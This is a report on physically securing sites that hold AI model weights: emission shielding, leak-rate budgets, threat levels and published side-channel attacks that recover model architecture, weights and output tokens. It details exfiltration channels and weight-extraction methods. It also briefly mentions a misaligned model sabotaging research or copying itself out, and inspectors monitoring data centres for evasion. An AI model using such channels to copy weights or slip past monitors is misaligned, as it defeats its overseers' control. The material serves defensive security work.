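# Physical security for sites that hold AI model weights: secure rooms, radio shielding, soundproofing and covered indicator lights

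## What a secure site for AI weights protects, and against whom

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions or trillions of them, and anyone who has a copy, along with a comparatively short program that sets out how to combine them, can run the model. A secure site for weights is a building, or a group of rooms inside one, designed to keep the weights from getting out. Besides locks and guards, it needs protection against leaks from the machines themselves, which give off radio waves, draw varying amounts of power, hum and blink. These signals can carry information out of the site even when no person or network cable crosses its walls.

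Stealing a model costs far less than making one. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already held the weights could at the time produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) for less than half a cent. A thief also escapes the owner's controls. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained that the owner can monitor a model only on its own servers and that further training can remove the refusals a developer built in.

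### Where the weights are readable

Encryption scrambles a file so that only the holder of a key can read it. Operators can encrypt weights while moving them between sites or storing them on disks, but the system has to decrypt them to run the model. The accelerator (the specialised chip, usually a GPU, that does the model's arithmetic) has to multiply the weights by numbers that come from the user's prompt, and it can't usefully do this with weights under ordinary encryption. The readable weights then stay in the accelerator's memory for as long as the model serves users, which may be all day. They also pass through its compute cores and, unless the system prevents it, through the host computer that feeds the accelerator.

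Homomorphic encryption, which permits some arithmetic on encrypted data, would in principle let a model run without its weights being decrypted. In 2024, Nevo thought that its overheads were huge and that it did not yet work for large networks. Confidential computing is closer to practical use. The chip has a sealed-off area that holds the only copy of the decryption key and runs only code that the owner has approved and signed. The weights are still unencrypted inside the chip, but far fewer people and programs can reach them. Almost all of RAND's experts favoured confidential computing. Nevo did too, but cautioned that it does not stop sophisticated physical attacks and needs extra work to stop side-channel attacks.

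Hardware has since improved, but this limit remains. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily targeted AI sites, notes that makers of commercial accelerators still leave physical attacks out of their threat models. It calls for tamper protection on the compute cores and the accelerator memory, because the data there has to be unencrypted. RAND points out that an intruder who reaches the machine can also plant a device or a program and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data, without having to break any encryption.

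### What else is worth stealing

Several kinds of leak are more likely to expose an encryption key than the weights themselves. RAND reports that many people think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through physical emissions, because the file is so large and the channels are so slow. A typical encryption key is only 256 bits long, and a thief who has it can decrypt a copy of the weights obtained another way, or log in as someone with access.

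A model's architecture is an algorithmic secret that an engineer can memorise, and many more staff need to know it than need to read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues extend protection to any research or software that would help a rival build a comparable model, and to the inputs and outputs of the protected models. An attacker can tamper with inputs to poison a model or plant a hidden behaviour in it, or collect outputs in bulk to train an imitation.

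A site may also need to protect conversations. *Side Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020), points out that most highly confidential information begins as speech or keystrokes, before any encryption applies to it. This is less of a concern at a site where only the occasional technician works than in an office where researchers discuss training methods. The owner has to decide early which of these losses matter, because the choice of building rules depends on it.

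### Side channels, covert channels and physical entry

A side channel is an accidental leak of information through a medium not designed for communication. For example, the keys on a keyboard sound slightly different, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers had recovered a password from the sound of typing alone, using the microphone of a phone on the same desk.

A covert channel deliberately uses the kind of signal that a side channel leaks by accident. Anderson learned to program in 1972 on an IBM 1401 at a schools' computer centre in Glasgow, where a radio tuned to the machine's 1.5 MHz clock gave out a loud whistle that changed with the data. This was a side channel, and some users debugged their programs by listening to it. A schoolmate then wrote routines of different lengths and called them in sequence to make the computer play tunes. A program could use the same method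 to send a file, though slowly.

The difference between side channels and covert channels affects how a defence should be designed. An eavesdropper on a side channel can use only what the machine emits in normal work. The sender in a covert channel can choose the component that emits the strongest signal, transmit slowly, and repeat the message until it is received, but someone must first get malicious software or a hidden device inside.

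Physical entry is the most straightforward of the three. In a case that RAND cites, attackers posing as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed keystroke recorders on the computers, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Entry is often only the first step, and a device left behind carries out the rest of the attack. Side-channel attacks are one of 38 attack vectors on RAND's list, many of which go through software or staff, so even a perfectly shielded room protects a model poorly if the password rules are careless.

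### Decibels, near and far fields, red and black

Engineers state the strength of a leak, and of whatever blocks it, in decibels (dB). The decibel expresses a ratio of two powers:

dB = 10 × log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

Ten decibels (dB) is a factor of ten in power, 20 dB a factor of a hundred, and 100 dB a factor of ten billion; 3 dB is roughly a doubling. Losses in decibels add, so if a wall takes 40 dB off a signal and the distance to the receiver takes off another 30 dB, the total loss is 70 dB and one ten-millionth of the power arrives. Whether the receiver can recover the signal depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the arriving signal divided by the power of the background noise at the receiver.

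Radio signals weaken with distance at a different rate close to their source than far from it. In the far field, where the waves travel freely, power falls by 6 dB with each doubling of distance. After campaigners eavesdropped on voting machines from several tens of metres away in 2006, the Dutch government required machines with emissions 12 dB lower than those of a grade of equipment considered safe at 20 metres. A 12 dB reduction corresponds to halving the distance twice, so the new machines should be safe at 5 metres.

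In the near field, signal strength drops much more steeply with distance, by up to 18 dB per doubling. For a small source, the near field extends about one-sixth of a wavelength, which is about 5 centimetres at 1 GHz, near the speed of a processor clock, and nearly 50 metres at 1 MHz. Researchers who study chips often hold a probe almost against the package, where the near field is strong. Their measurements are a poor guide to what an antenna across the street would pick up, because it receives only the part of the signal that radiates.

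The military has long separated red equipment, which carries confidential data in readable form, from black equipment, which can send signals to the outside world. Filters, shields and distance keep the two apart, because a red machine can induce its signal on a black cable that runs past it. Anderson warns that the operations room of an air base may have hundreds of cables leading out, and that filtering them all and policing every later change can cost millions. Thiergart and colleagues use the colours differently in their draft, where a Red Zone is an area where protected information may be processed or stored, and a Black Zone is one with no network path to that information. The lack of a network path doesn't prevent induced signals, so a Black Zone can still pick up what the Red Zone emits.

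### TEMPEST: from a wartime accident to a classified standard

TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of emissions that reveal what a machine is processing. The best public account of its origin is *TEMPEST*, a 1972 internal history that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007. During the Second World War, the Army and Navy enciphered teletype messages with a mixing device from Bell Telephone. A Bell researcher testing one noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the device stepped, and found he could read the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps did not believe this could work in the field, so Bell's engineers installed themselves on New York's Varick Street, opposite a Signal Corps cipher centre some 24 metres (80 feet) away, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours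 later, they produced about 75 per cent of the text.

Bell proposed three remedies, which are still standard: shielding against signals radiated through space, filtering for signals carried along wires, and masking, which hides the signal among others. It built a mixer with shielding and filtering, but the Signal Corps turned it down because the casing trapped heat, made maintenance difficult and got in the way of the controls. Instead, the Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. The zone extended about 50 feet in each direction, less than the width of the gap on Varick Street.

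The matter then lapsed until 1951, when the CIA, working with the same mixer, read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New rules called for 200 feet of controlled ground in every direction, or at least ten teletypes running at once. NSA admits that the 200 feet was arbitrary, based on what most stations could manage rather than on how far away interception was possible.

The public learned of all this in 1985, when van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* showed that an ordinary television set, with about $15 of added electronics, could display the contents of a computer screen some distance away. All the terminals that van Eck, who worked at the laboratories of the Dutch telephone company, tested met the interference limits then proposed for office equipment. He still got a clear picture at about 50 metres from units in plastic cases and about 10 metres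 from units in metal ones. He repeated the demonstration with the BBC from a van in London in daylight, and although many people watched, nobody asked what the crew was doing.

The distance usually quoted from Van Eck's paper, 1 kilometre, is an estimate. Moving from 50 metres to 1,000 weakens the signal by 26 dB in the far field. Van Eck expected to recover at least 10 dB with a better antenna and perhaps 3 dB from reflections, which leaves about 13 dB to come from the stronger emissions he had found between the television bands. That is plausible, but the paper describes no test in which anyone read a screen from a kilometre away by that method. Screens of that period were also easy to eavesdrop on because they sent out the same picture dozens of times a second.

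Anderson writes that NATO countries spent billions of dollars a year on shielded equipment from the 1960s on, then discovered after the Cold War that usually nobody had been listening. They moved to a cheaper system of zones, which grades equipment by the distance at which its emissions stop being exploitable: 1 metre for Zone 0, then 20, 120 and 1,200 metres for Zones 1 to 3. Ordinary commercial equipment is usually Zone 2, so an agency can put its most sensitive machines furthest from the fence and shield only where it must. Anderson adds that, according to the documents Edward Snowden leaked, the US used such eavesdropping mainly against diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York, and only those of the few countries whose computers it could not reach with malware.

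That record is a reason to doubt the threat to an ordinary office. It is less reassuring for a site that holds frontier weights, because such a site is isolated from the internet so that it will be one of the few that malware cannot easily reach.

### What the law asks of a private company

The United States apparently requires very little of companies in controlling emanations, the signals that electronic equipment gives off unintentionally. The fullest recent survey is *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a memorandum that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, wrote for Senator Ron Wyden in January. A 1981 national policy made the head of each federal agency responsible for controlling emanations and for seeing that the agency's contractors complied. A company that works for such an agency could therefore be subject to TEMPEST rules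 through its contract. Jaikaran and Benson could not establish how far agencies apply the policy today, and they found no uniform policy across the government.

No federal statute deals comprehensively with TEMPEST in consumer goods. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has in some cases treated a failure to encrypt as one. The Federal Communications Commission can set performance standards for home electronics, but neither agency's power is aimed at emanations. The memorandum does not discuss private data centres, and it identifies no rule that would require an AI company to shield its own models.

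Jaikaran and Benson report that the technical specifications for controlling TEMPEST risks are not public, so a private builder who wants to meet the government's limits may not be able to find out what they are. In March 2026, Senator Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to examine the scale of the threat to the private sector and whether the government could release more information. That agency last reviewed the subject in 1986, according to their letter, which Wyden's office (2026) published with the memorandum.

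According to the memorandum, data centres also get some protection from running so many machines at once, because their emissions mask one another. The early rule about running ten teletypes at once relied on the same assumption. Van Eck tested it on screens and found that it failed, because each screen radiated most strongly at its own frequencies and a receiver could pick one out. His result does not carry over directly to racks of accelerators, but it is a reason to measure their emissions before relying on masking.

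### Who is trying to get in

With no legal standard to follow, a builder has to start by deciding which attackers to defend against. RAND developed the scale that most of this field now uses after interviewing about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The scale has five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of operation a system can withstand. The resource figures in the table are those Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris for a single operation.

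| Level | What the system should withstand | Resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Hobbyist means |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million, or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million |
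| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Possibly thousands of people and $1 billion |

RAND describes its first four security levels as systems that can "likely" thwart the attack, but SL5 only as a system that could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Side-channel attacks were among the subjects they disagreed on most, so any confident figure for that risk goes beyond what this group could settle.

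Thiergart and colleagues address SL5, the top of the scale. Their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the operation, have a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use state infrastructure and access built up over decades. The draft mainly concerns a site belonging to a company that is close to automating AI research and whose models may be worth more to it for internal use than as products. The expected attacks come through insiders, suppliers, break-ins, networks, side channels and malicious inputs. Thiergart and colleagues also class a misaligned model, which might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, as a distinct form of insider threat, though this version has no measures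 specific to it.

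## How much each kind of leak could carry away

An attacker with the means that Thiergart and colleagues assume will probably find some physical effect that carries information out of the building. A site's designer has more control over how fast information can leak than over whether it leaks. A leakage budget caps the total rate across all unintended routes out of the site. To set it, the designer needs to know how large the secret is and how long a thief could keep listening.

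### What limits the speed of a leak

The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, gives the highest rate at which data can pass reliably through a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency band open to the sender, and it determines how many separate pulses the sender can transmit each second. S and N are the signal and noise powers at the receiver, so S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, expressed as a plain ratio, not in decibels. The logarithm converts the number of signal levels the receiver can tell apart into bits.

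A shield lowers the signal S and a jammer raises the noise N. Both reduce the capacity C, but the first decibels reduce it much less than later ones. Suppose a signal in a 1 MHz band arrives 30 dB above the noise, so the capacity is about 10 Mbit/s (million bits per second). A shield that takes off 30 dB leaves signal and noise equal, and the capacity is still 1 Mbit/s. Another 30 dB cuts it to 1.4 kbit/s (thousand bits per second), about 700 times less. Once the signal is well below the noise, each further 10 dB divides the capacity by ten, and a wider band hardly helps the sender because it lets in more noise. A mediocre shield around a strong emitter may therefore do little good.

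The fullest attempt to apply this to AI data centres is MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey that came out of a three-week research sprint at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of its examples is a band 1 GHz wide that the defender wants to hold to 1 kbit/s. The capacity is then a millionth of the bandwidth, so

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007, or about −62 dB.

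The signal has to arrive with less than a millionth of the power of the noise. The shielding needed depends on the signal's original strength. A signal that would otherwise arrive 38 dB above the noise needs 100 dB of shielding. MIRI reports that some enclosures designed to NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification for radio-shielded enclosures, provide this much shielding between 100 MHz and 10 GHz.

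The survey combines the defender's options into one bound on the signal-to-noise ratio, S/N ≤ P × a / J. P is the most power a sender can use without inspectors or sensors noticing, a is the fraction that gets through the shield, and J is the power of the jamming. The jamming has to be unpredictable, because a receiver can subtract noise it can predict. The defender knows the noise, so they can subtract it and keep listening for hidden signals. MIRI cites a demonstration in which ordinary radios removed 39 dB of their own jamming.

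A powerful jammer can still give a false sense of safety. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (2020) sent data by modulating the radio emissions of a computer's memory clock. To meet interference rules, manufacturers make the clock's frequency vary slightly, which spreads its emissions over a wide band. The receiver reversed this variation, which concentrated the signal and spread out random noise. The researchers suggest jamming with noise whose frequency varies in the same pattern as the clock's.

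Real transmitters fall short of the theoretical capacity. *ODINI* (2018), which tested transmission by low-frequency magnetic fields, calculated capacities of 30 to 300 bit/s for desktops and servers at various distances but measured working rates of 1 to 40 bit/s. A leak budget should still use the calculated capacity, because techniques improve. In 2015, GSMem transmitted 1 kbit/s through the memory clock's emissions, and Zhan and colleagues later reached 300 kbit/s.

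### How long a theft would take

The time needed to steal a secret is its size in bits divided by the rate of the leak. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 560 billion bits. At 5 kbit/s, it would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years, to send. The table shows this calculation for other secrets and rates, assuming transmission without errors or pauses.

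| Secret | 40 bit/s | 5 kbit/s | 100 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 6 seconds | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| Ten pages of text (30,000 characters) | 1.7 hours | 48 seconds | 2 seconds | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits per weight | 440 years | 3.5 years | 65 days | 6.5 days | 16 hours |
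| Trillion-parameter model, 8 bits per weight | 6,300 years | 51 years | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9 days |

A slow leak can therefore expose keys, passwords and short descriptions of a training method, but only a fast leak threatens the weights of a large model. *BeatCoin* (2018) shows that a cryptocurrency wallet's private keys could leak over power lines in seconds or minutes, at rates far too slow for a large file. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the policy institute IAPS that drew on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size.

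A model's outputs are much more compact than its weights. Seventeen bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 130,000, so a 5 kbit/s leak can carry nearly 300 tokens a second, or about 25 million a day. At that rate, a thief would need half a century to take a trillion-parameter model, but could collect about 760 million tokens of its output in a month and use them to train an imitation.

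### Compression, partial theft and add-ons

A thief can shrink the weights before sending them out. Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 halves the times in the table but makes the model somewhat worse. A model stored at 16 bits takes twice as long as the table shows unless the thief rounds it first. Ordinary file compression saves less time, because trained weights look much like random numbers. None of these methods would shorten a leak from 50 years to a few weeks.

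An intruder could reduce the amount of data to leak by training a smaller imitation of the model inside the site. Seven billion parameters at 4 bits each come to 28 billion bits, which would take about three days to leak at 100 kbit/s and 65 days at 5 kbit/s. The imitation would be weaker than the original, and the intruder would need to take over a lot of computing power to train it, which the operator ought to notice.

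A thief who gets half of a model's weights usually gets much less than half its value, because each layer works on the output of the one before and the model can't run with a gap in the middle. But a thief with most of the layers might be able to train replacements for the rest, so a theft interrupted at 90 per cent may still have succeeded. Some models are also divided into "experts", only a few of which process any one token, and a thief might leave out those that matter least for the intended use.

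Small fine-tuned add-ons, often called adapters, change these estimates most. An adapter is a comparatively small set of extra numbers that a developer trains while leaving the model's original weights fixed. An adapter with 100 million numbers at 8 bits each would leak in a little over two hours at 100 kbit/s, and in less than two days at 5 kbit/s. It is useless without the model it was trained for, so the danger is mainly where a company has adapted an openly published model or where the thief already has the base weights. A company in either position should set its budget by the size of the adapter.

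### Rates that experiments have reached

MIRI collects published rates for most of the ways data can leak from a data centre, and its main figures for radio and sound agree with the original papers. For radio, Zhan and colleagues reached 300 kbit/s with the antenna close to the machine and 100 kbit/s through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. But their machines were desktops with an older generation of memory, and when the machines had metal cases, the signal was usable only up to about 3 metres away. Yu, Fu and colleagues object that most work on memory emissions assumed an ideal radio environment and an attacker whose equipment stays in one place.

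*PowerHammer* (2018) reached the survey's 1 kbit/s for power lines only with a desktop, where software sent the signal by varying the processor's workload. A server managed 100 bit/s without errors and 333 bit/s with about one bit in twenty wrong, and the desktop's rate fell to 10 bit/s when the signal was measured at the building's main electrical panel. The thief also has to clamp a probe to the power line, so MIRI's description of the attack as software-only is true only of the sender. *Your Noise, My Signal* (2020) reached 28 bit/s at 27 metres. *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis* (Wolf, Larson and Thornton, 2026) came closest to data-centre conditions, showing a rate of at least 1 bit/s with a rack of servers and a nearby outlet on the same circuit. A hidden power-line modem would be far faster, since household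 models carry several megabits per second.

The survey wrongly gives the magnetic-field rate in *ODINI* as 40 bit/s at 1.5 metres. The experiment reached that rate without errors only when the sensor was within about 10 centimetres of the computer. At 1 metre the rate was 1 bit/s, and one recording from a server at 1.5 metres carried 5 bit/s. *ODINI* lists its highest rate and its longest distance side by side, which may explain the mistake. The error doesn't matter for weights, which could never leave by this route, but it would mislead a builder deciding how far to keep visitors from a machine that holds keys.

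Sound carries data quickly only with purpose-built hardware. Jiang and Wright (2017), in *Indoor airborne ultrasonic wireless communication using OFDM methods*, sent 800 kbit/s over 0.7 metres of air and 45 kbit/s over 11 metres. A thesis on the same equipment, *Airborne ultrasonic communications using multiple parallel channels*, confirms the survey's figure of 180 kbit/s at 6 metres. Rates are far higher through solid metal. Lawry and colleagues (2013), in *A high-performance ultrasonic system for the simultaneous transmission of data and power*, sent 17.37 Mbit/s through a steel wall, with a transducer lined up on each side. Software that can use only a computer's own parts is much slower. Zhan and colleagues' comparison lists 230 bit/s for loudspeakers and 0.25 bit/s for cooling fans.

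An indicator light can leak data as fast as radio if the thief can see the light. *LaserShark* (2021) reported 100 kbit/s at 25 metres from a green light on an office telephone, with one bit in a thousand wrong. The detector, rather than the light, limited the speed. *LED-it-GO* (2017) reported 4 kbit/s from a computer's hard-drive light.

The evidence is weakest for leaks through cooling water. The survey cites a 4 Mbit/s ultrasonic link, but that signal crossed a layer of water between two steel walls rather than travelling along a pipe. Its other figure, hundreds of kilobits per second for an electrical signal in the water, is a rough calculation for a 2-metre column.

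| Channel | Demonstrated rate and distance | What the attacker needs inside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Readable screen picture at about 50 m | Nothing | van Eck |
| Radio | 300 kbit/s close to the machine; 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Malicious software | Zhan and colleagues |
| Power line | 1 kbit/s (desktop) or 333 bit/s (server) on the machine's own supply; 10 bit/s (desktop) at the main panel | Malicious software, plus a probe on the line | *PowerHammer* |
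| Power line | 28 bit/s at 27 m | Malicious software | *Your Noise, My Signal* |
| Power line | At least 1 bit/s from a server rack, at a nearby outlet | Malicious software | Wolf and colleagues |
| Sound in air | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m; 45 kbit/s at 11 m | Planted hardware | Jiang and Wright |
| Sound in solids | 17.37 Mbit/s through 63.5 mm of steel | Planted hardware on both sides | Lawry and colleagues |
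| Coolant | None along a pipe; estimated at hundreds of kbit/s over 2 m | Planted hardware | MIRI |
| Light | 100 kbit/s at 25 m, in line of sight | Malicious software | *LaserShark* |
| Low-frequency magnetic field | 40 bit/s at up to 10 cm; 1 bit/s at 1 m | Malicious software | *ODINI* |

The fastest channel that needs only software runs at 300 kbit/s. At that rate, leaking a trillion-parameter model would take about ten months, and an antenna would have to stay beside the machine the whole time. Taking such a model within days would require planted hardware. However, none of these experiments used a rack of AI accelerators, which draws far more power than a desktop. IAPS thinks current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and notes that independent researchers can't easily check because the designs are proprietary.

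The budget has to cover the whole site, because several slow leaks can add up to a fast one. *Your Noise, My Signal* describes an attack that read data from four computers at once with a single receiver, which was possible because their power supplies switched at different frequencies. Commercial power filters typically let through frequencies up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that a 10 kHz gap could carry 10 kbit/s if signal and noise were equal, or 67 kbit/s if the signal were 20 dB stronger. A group of eight racks has 64 power cables, which together could carry between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s. At the higher rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about three weeks to leak.

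### A cheating owner and an outside thief

MIRI's survey addresses a different problem. It considers an international agreement that restricts what AI chips may do, under which inspectors monitor the data cables of another party's data centre. The site's owner is the one trying to get information past the monitors, and it loses if the inspectors catch it even once. Under those conditions, MIRI expects the defence to win at a reasonable cost, though it recommends that the parties first build a prototype and have people try to defeat it.

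An outside thief has fewer opportunities than the owner in the survey, who can build transmitters into servers and walls at leisure. The thief has to smuggle them in or corrupt a supplier. But a thief is less deterred by the threat of discovery. An owner bound by an agreement has to stay undetected indefinitely, while a state that already has the weights may not much mind if the victim finds out.

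The survey also accepts a few kilobits per second of leakage, because that is useless for training a model across several sites and nearly useless for secretly running one. This saves a great deal of money on defences. The survey's calculations also apply to theft, but its tolerance is safe only for large files. A leak of 5 kbit/s is enough to send a 256-bit key about twenty times a second. A site that holds keys also can't dismiss magnetic and thermal leaks as too slow to matter, as the survey does.

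### The cap on outbound data

Thiergart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the network. Their draft places protected models in a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network whose machines can access the weights directly. It requires hardware at the enclave's boundary to limit how much data can leave per second, so even an unnoticed theft over the network can't exceed that rate. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

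The draft leaves the bandwidth cap to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker. For the theft of a trillion-parameter model to take ten years, the cap would be about 25 kbit/s, or some 1,500 tokens a second at 17 bits each. The draft suggests that operators could stay within such a cap by stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning, sending summaries instead of raw results, and moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave.

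This works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, an assumption the draft acknowledges. The assumption is plausible for a site devoted to internal research and much less so for a public service. MIRI allows several gigabits per second for a group of racks serving customers, and a 1 Gbit/s link could carry out a trillion-parameter model in a little over two hours. Sending only text would need far less bandwidth, about 10 Mbit/s for eight racks of 72 accelerators with each accelerator producing 1,000 tokens a second, but even that rate could carry out the model in nine days. The draft calls for other controls where the assumption fails but doesn't specify them.

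A thief facing a network cap will use any physical leak that is faster. If the cap is 25 kbit/s and stealing the weights over the network would take ten years, also using a radio leak of 100 kbit/s would cut the time to two years. A leak equal to the cap would cut it to five. Physical leaks should therefore add up to a small fraction of the cap. If they totalled a tenth of it, or 2.5 kbit/s, the theft would still take about nine years, and further shielding would add little protection for the weights.

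Keys need a separate defence, because a 256-bit key can pass through a 25 kbit/s cap in about a hundredth of a second. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping keys in a dedicated part of each accelerator that the host computer cannot read, so that malicious software on the host cannot send them out. The accelerator would still give off radio waves and draw varying power while using a key, and either could leak it.

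## What radio emissions reveal about a running model

Chips give off radio waves while they run a model, and a thief can record these without having any software inside the building. Since 2019, researchers have used such recordings to recover a model's architecture, some of its weights and, most recently, words of its output. Almost all the recovered weights came from small devices, with a probe close to the circuit board. The evidence for recovery from across a room is much stronger for architecture than for weights.

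### Why a working chip radiates

A chip contains billions of transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. Each time one switches, a small pulse of current flows and produces a changing magnetic field. The wires and copper tracks that carry the current act as antennas, so part of the energy leaves as radio waves.

The strongest signals come from clocks, the regular pulses that keep the parts of a computer in step. A chip's work changes the strength of these pulses, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit sound. For example, the signal from a GPU's memory clock varies as the GPU reads and writes its memory. A receiver tuned to that clock can pick up the pattern of this activity, which differs between the layers of a model (its successive stages of calculation).

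Finding a weight requires much finer detail. When a chip overwrites a stored number, the current depends slightly on how many of the number's bits flip between 0 and 1. Other activity on the chip hides this difference in a single recording, called a trace, so an attacker has to compare a great many traces.

### Recovering the architecture

This research began with microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household appliances. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from the emissions of such chips. The chips ran at no more than 84 MHz, and the researchers opened the chip packaging to get the probe closer.

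GPUs are easier to read in one respect because their power draw drops sharply between steps of a model, as the cores all finish one step before starting the next. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded these drops with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. From the signal recorded during a single batch of inputs, they could work out the number, type and size of the layers, even in image-recognition networks about 100 layers deep. The signal depended on the type of operation, not the values being computed, so the method could not recover weights.

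Recognising a model from a list of candidates is easier still. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used a single trace to identify which of 15 well-known image networks was running. They recorded the traces with a probe above the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and robots. The attacker already knew that the network was one of the 15.

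In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) replaced the probe with an antenna tuned to the memory-clock signal of an Nvidia RTX 2080, a gaming card, at about 1.7 GHz. From 2 metres away, and from behind a 16-centimetre drywall partition, they could pick out the main layers of two standard networks by eye in the signal. Very short layers looked alike, and small images produced a pattern too weak to read. They describe the results as preliminary and state that the method cannot steal a model's parameters.

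Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented the best result so far in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* in February 2026. They trained a neural network to interpret signals from five consumer GPUs, picked up by a receiver small enough to hide in a backpack. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average. At the standard distance of 1 metre, the system labelled 97.6 per cent of the signal with the right type of layer and got 94.0 per cent of the layers' settings right. With one of the cards, accuracy on layer types was still 86.7 per cent at 5 metres but fell to 42.3 per cent at 7. A concrete wall lowered accuracy on settings only from 88.4 to 85.7 per cent. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres away.

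These figures assume that the attacker has trained the system on similar equipment. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, average accuracy on layer types fell to 70.5 per cent. The system can recognise only layer types and settings that were in its training data, so it would do worst on a company's own unusual designs, which may be the part of the architecture most worth stealing. It would do much better at counting and measuring ordinary layers in a new arrangement. The experiments covered models in use, not in training, so they don't show that an antenna could pick up a company's training methods.

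### Recovering words of the output

A model's output can be valuable too, and the published evidence on recovering it from radio emissions is recent and limited to very close range. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, fixed a probe to the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, directly beneath its processor. It was running Llama 3.2 1B, an openly published language model with about a billion parameters. They recorded emissions during the last calculation before each word, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary.

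Their system was 97.2 per cent accurate at identifying which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model had produced, after training on about 84,500 traces of those words. A second version estimated the numbers that the model feeds into its final calculation, so it could guess at any of 128,000 tokens. For words that were not in its training data, the right token was among its first 100 guesses 67 per cent of the time. The estimates also revealed the general meaning of the user's prompt.

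The attack requires a second device running the same model, on which the attacker can record traces and see the matching internal numbers. The version that covers the whole vocabulary also requires the table the model uses to score tokens. Anyone can download the model and the table for Llama, but an outsider has neither for a secret model. Someone who had already stolen the weights could use the method to spy on what the owner did with them. An insider with access to the model could also prepare the attack.

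### How correlation analysis finds a weight

To recover a weight, an attacker takes advantage of the way a chip builds up its results. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

If the attacker knows the old total and the input, they can try every possible value of the weight. For each value, they calculate how many bits of the stored total would flip, then check whether these predictions rise and fall with the measured signal.

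Suppose the stored total is 6, or 0110 in binary. If the weight is 1, an input of 1 makes the total 7 (0111) and flips one bit, while an input of 2 makes it 8 (1000) and flips three. If the weight is 2, an input of 1 makes the total 8 and flips three bits, while an input of 2 makes it 10 (1010) and flips two. A stronger signal for the second input is therefore evidence that the weight is 1, and a weaker signal is evidence that it is 2.

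Noise makes any one such comparison too unreliable to use, but it averages out over thousands or millions of inputs. The predictions for the correct weight should then correlate best with the signal. Researchers measure success by how high the true weight ranks among the candidates, and the attack has worked when that weight ranks first.

An attacker can use one set of traces to recover thousands of weights, because each trace covers every multiplication in the part of the run that it records. Testing the candidate values still takes more computing as the number of weights grows. The attacker also has to know the order in which the software adds up its products, which they can learn by reverse-engineering the same software on their own device.

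### Weights from small GPUs

This method is much harder to apply to a GPU than to a microcontroller, because thousands of calculations overlap and their timing varies from run to run. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU's physical emissions. They removed the heat sinks from two Nvidia Jetson boards and placed a probe beside capacitors near the chip.

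On the older board, the Jetson Nano, researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network. The hardest of these required up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 8-bit weights. On average, 300,000 traces were enough, and recording them took a day.

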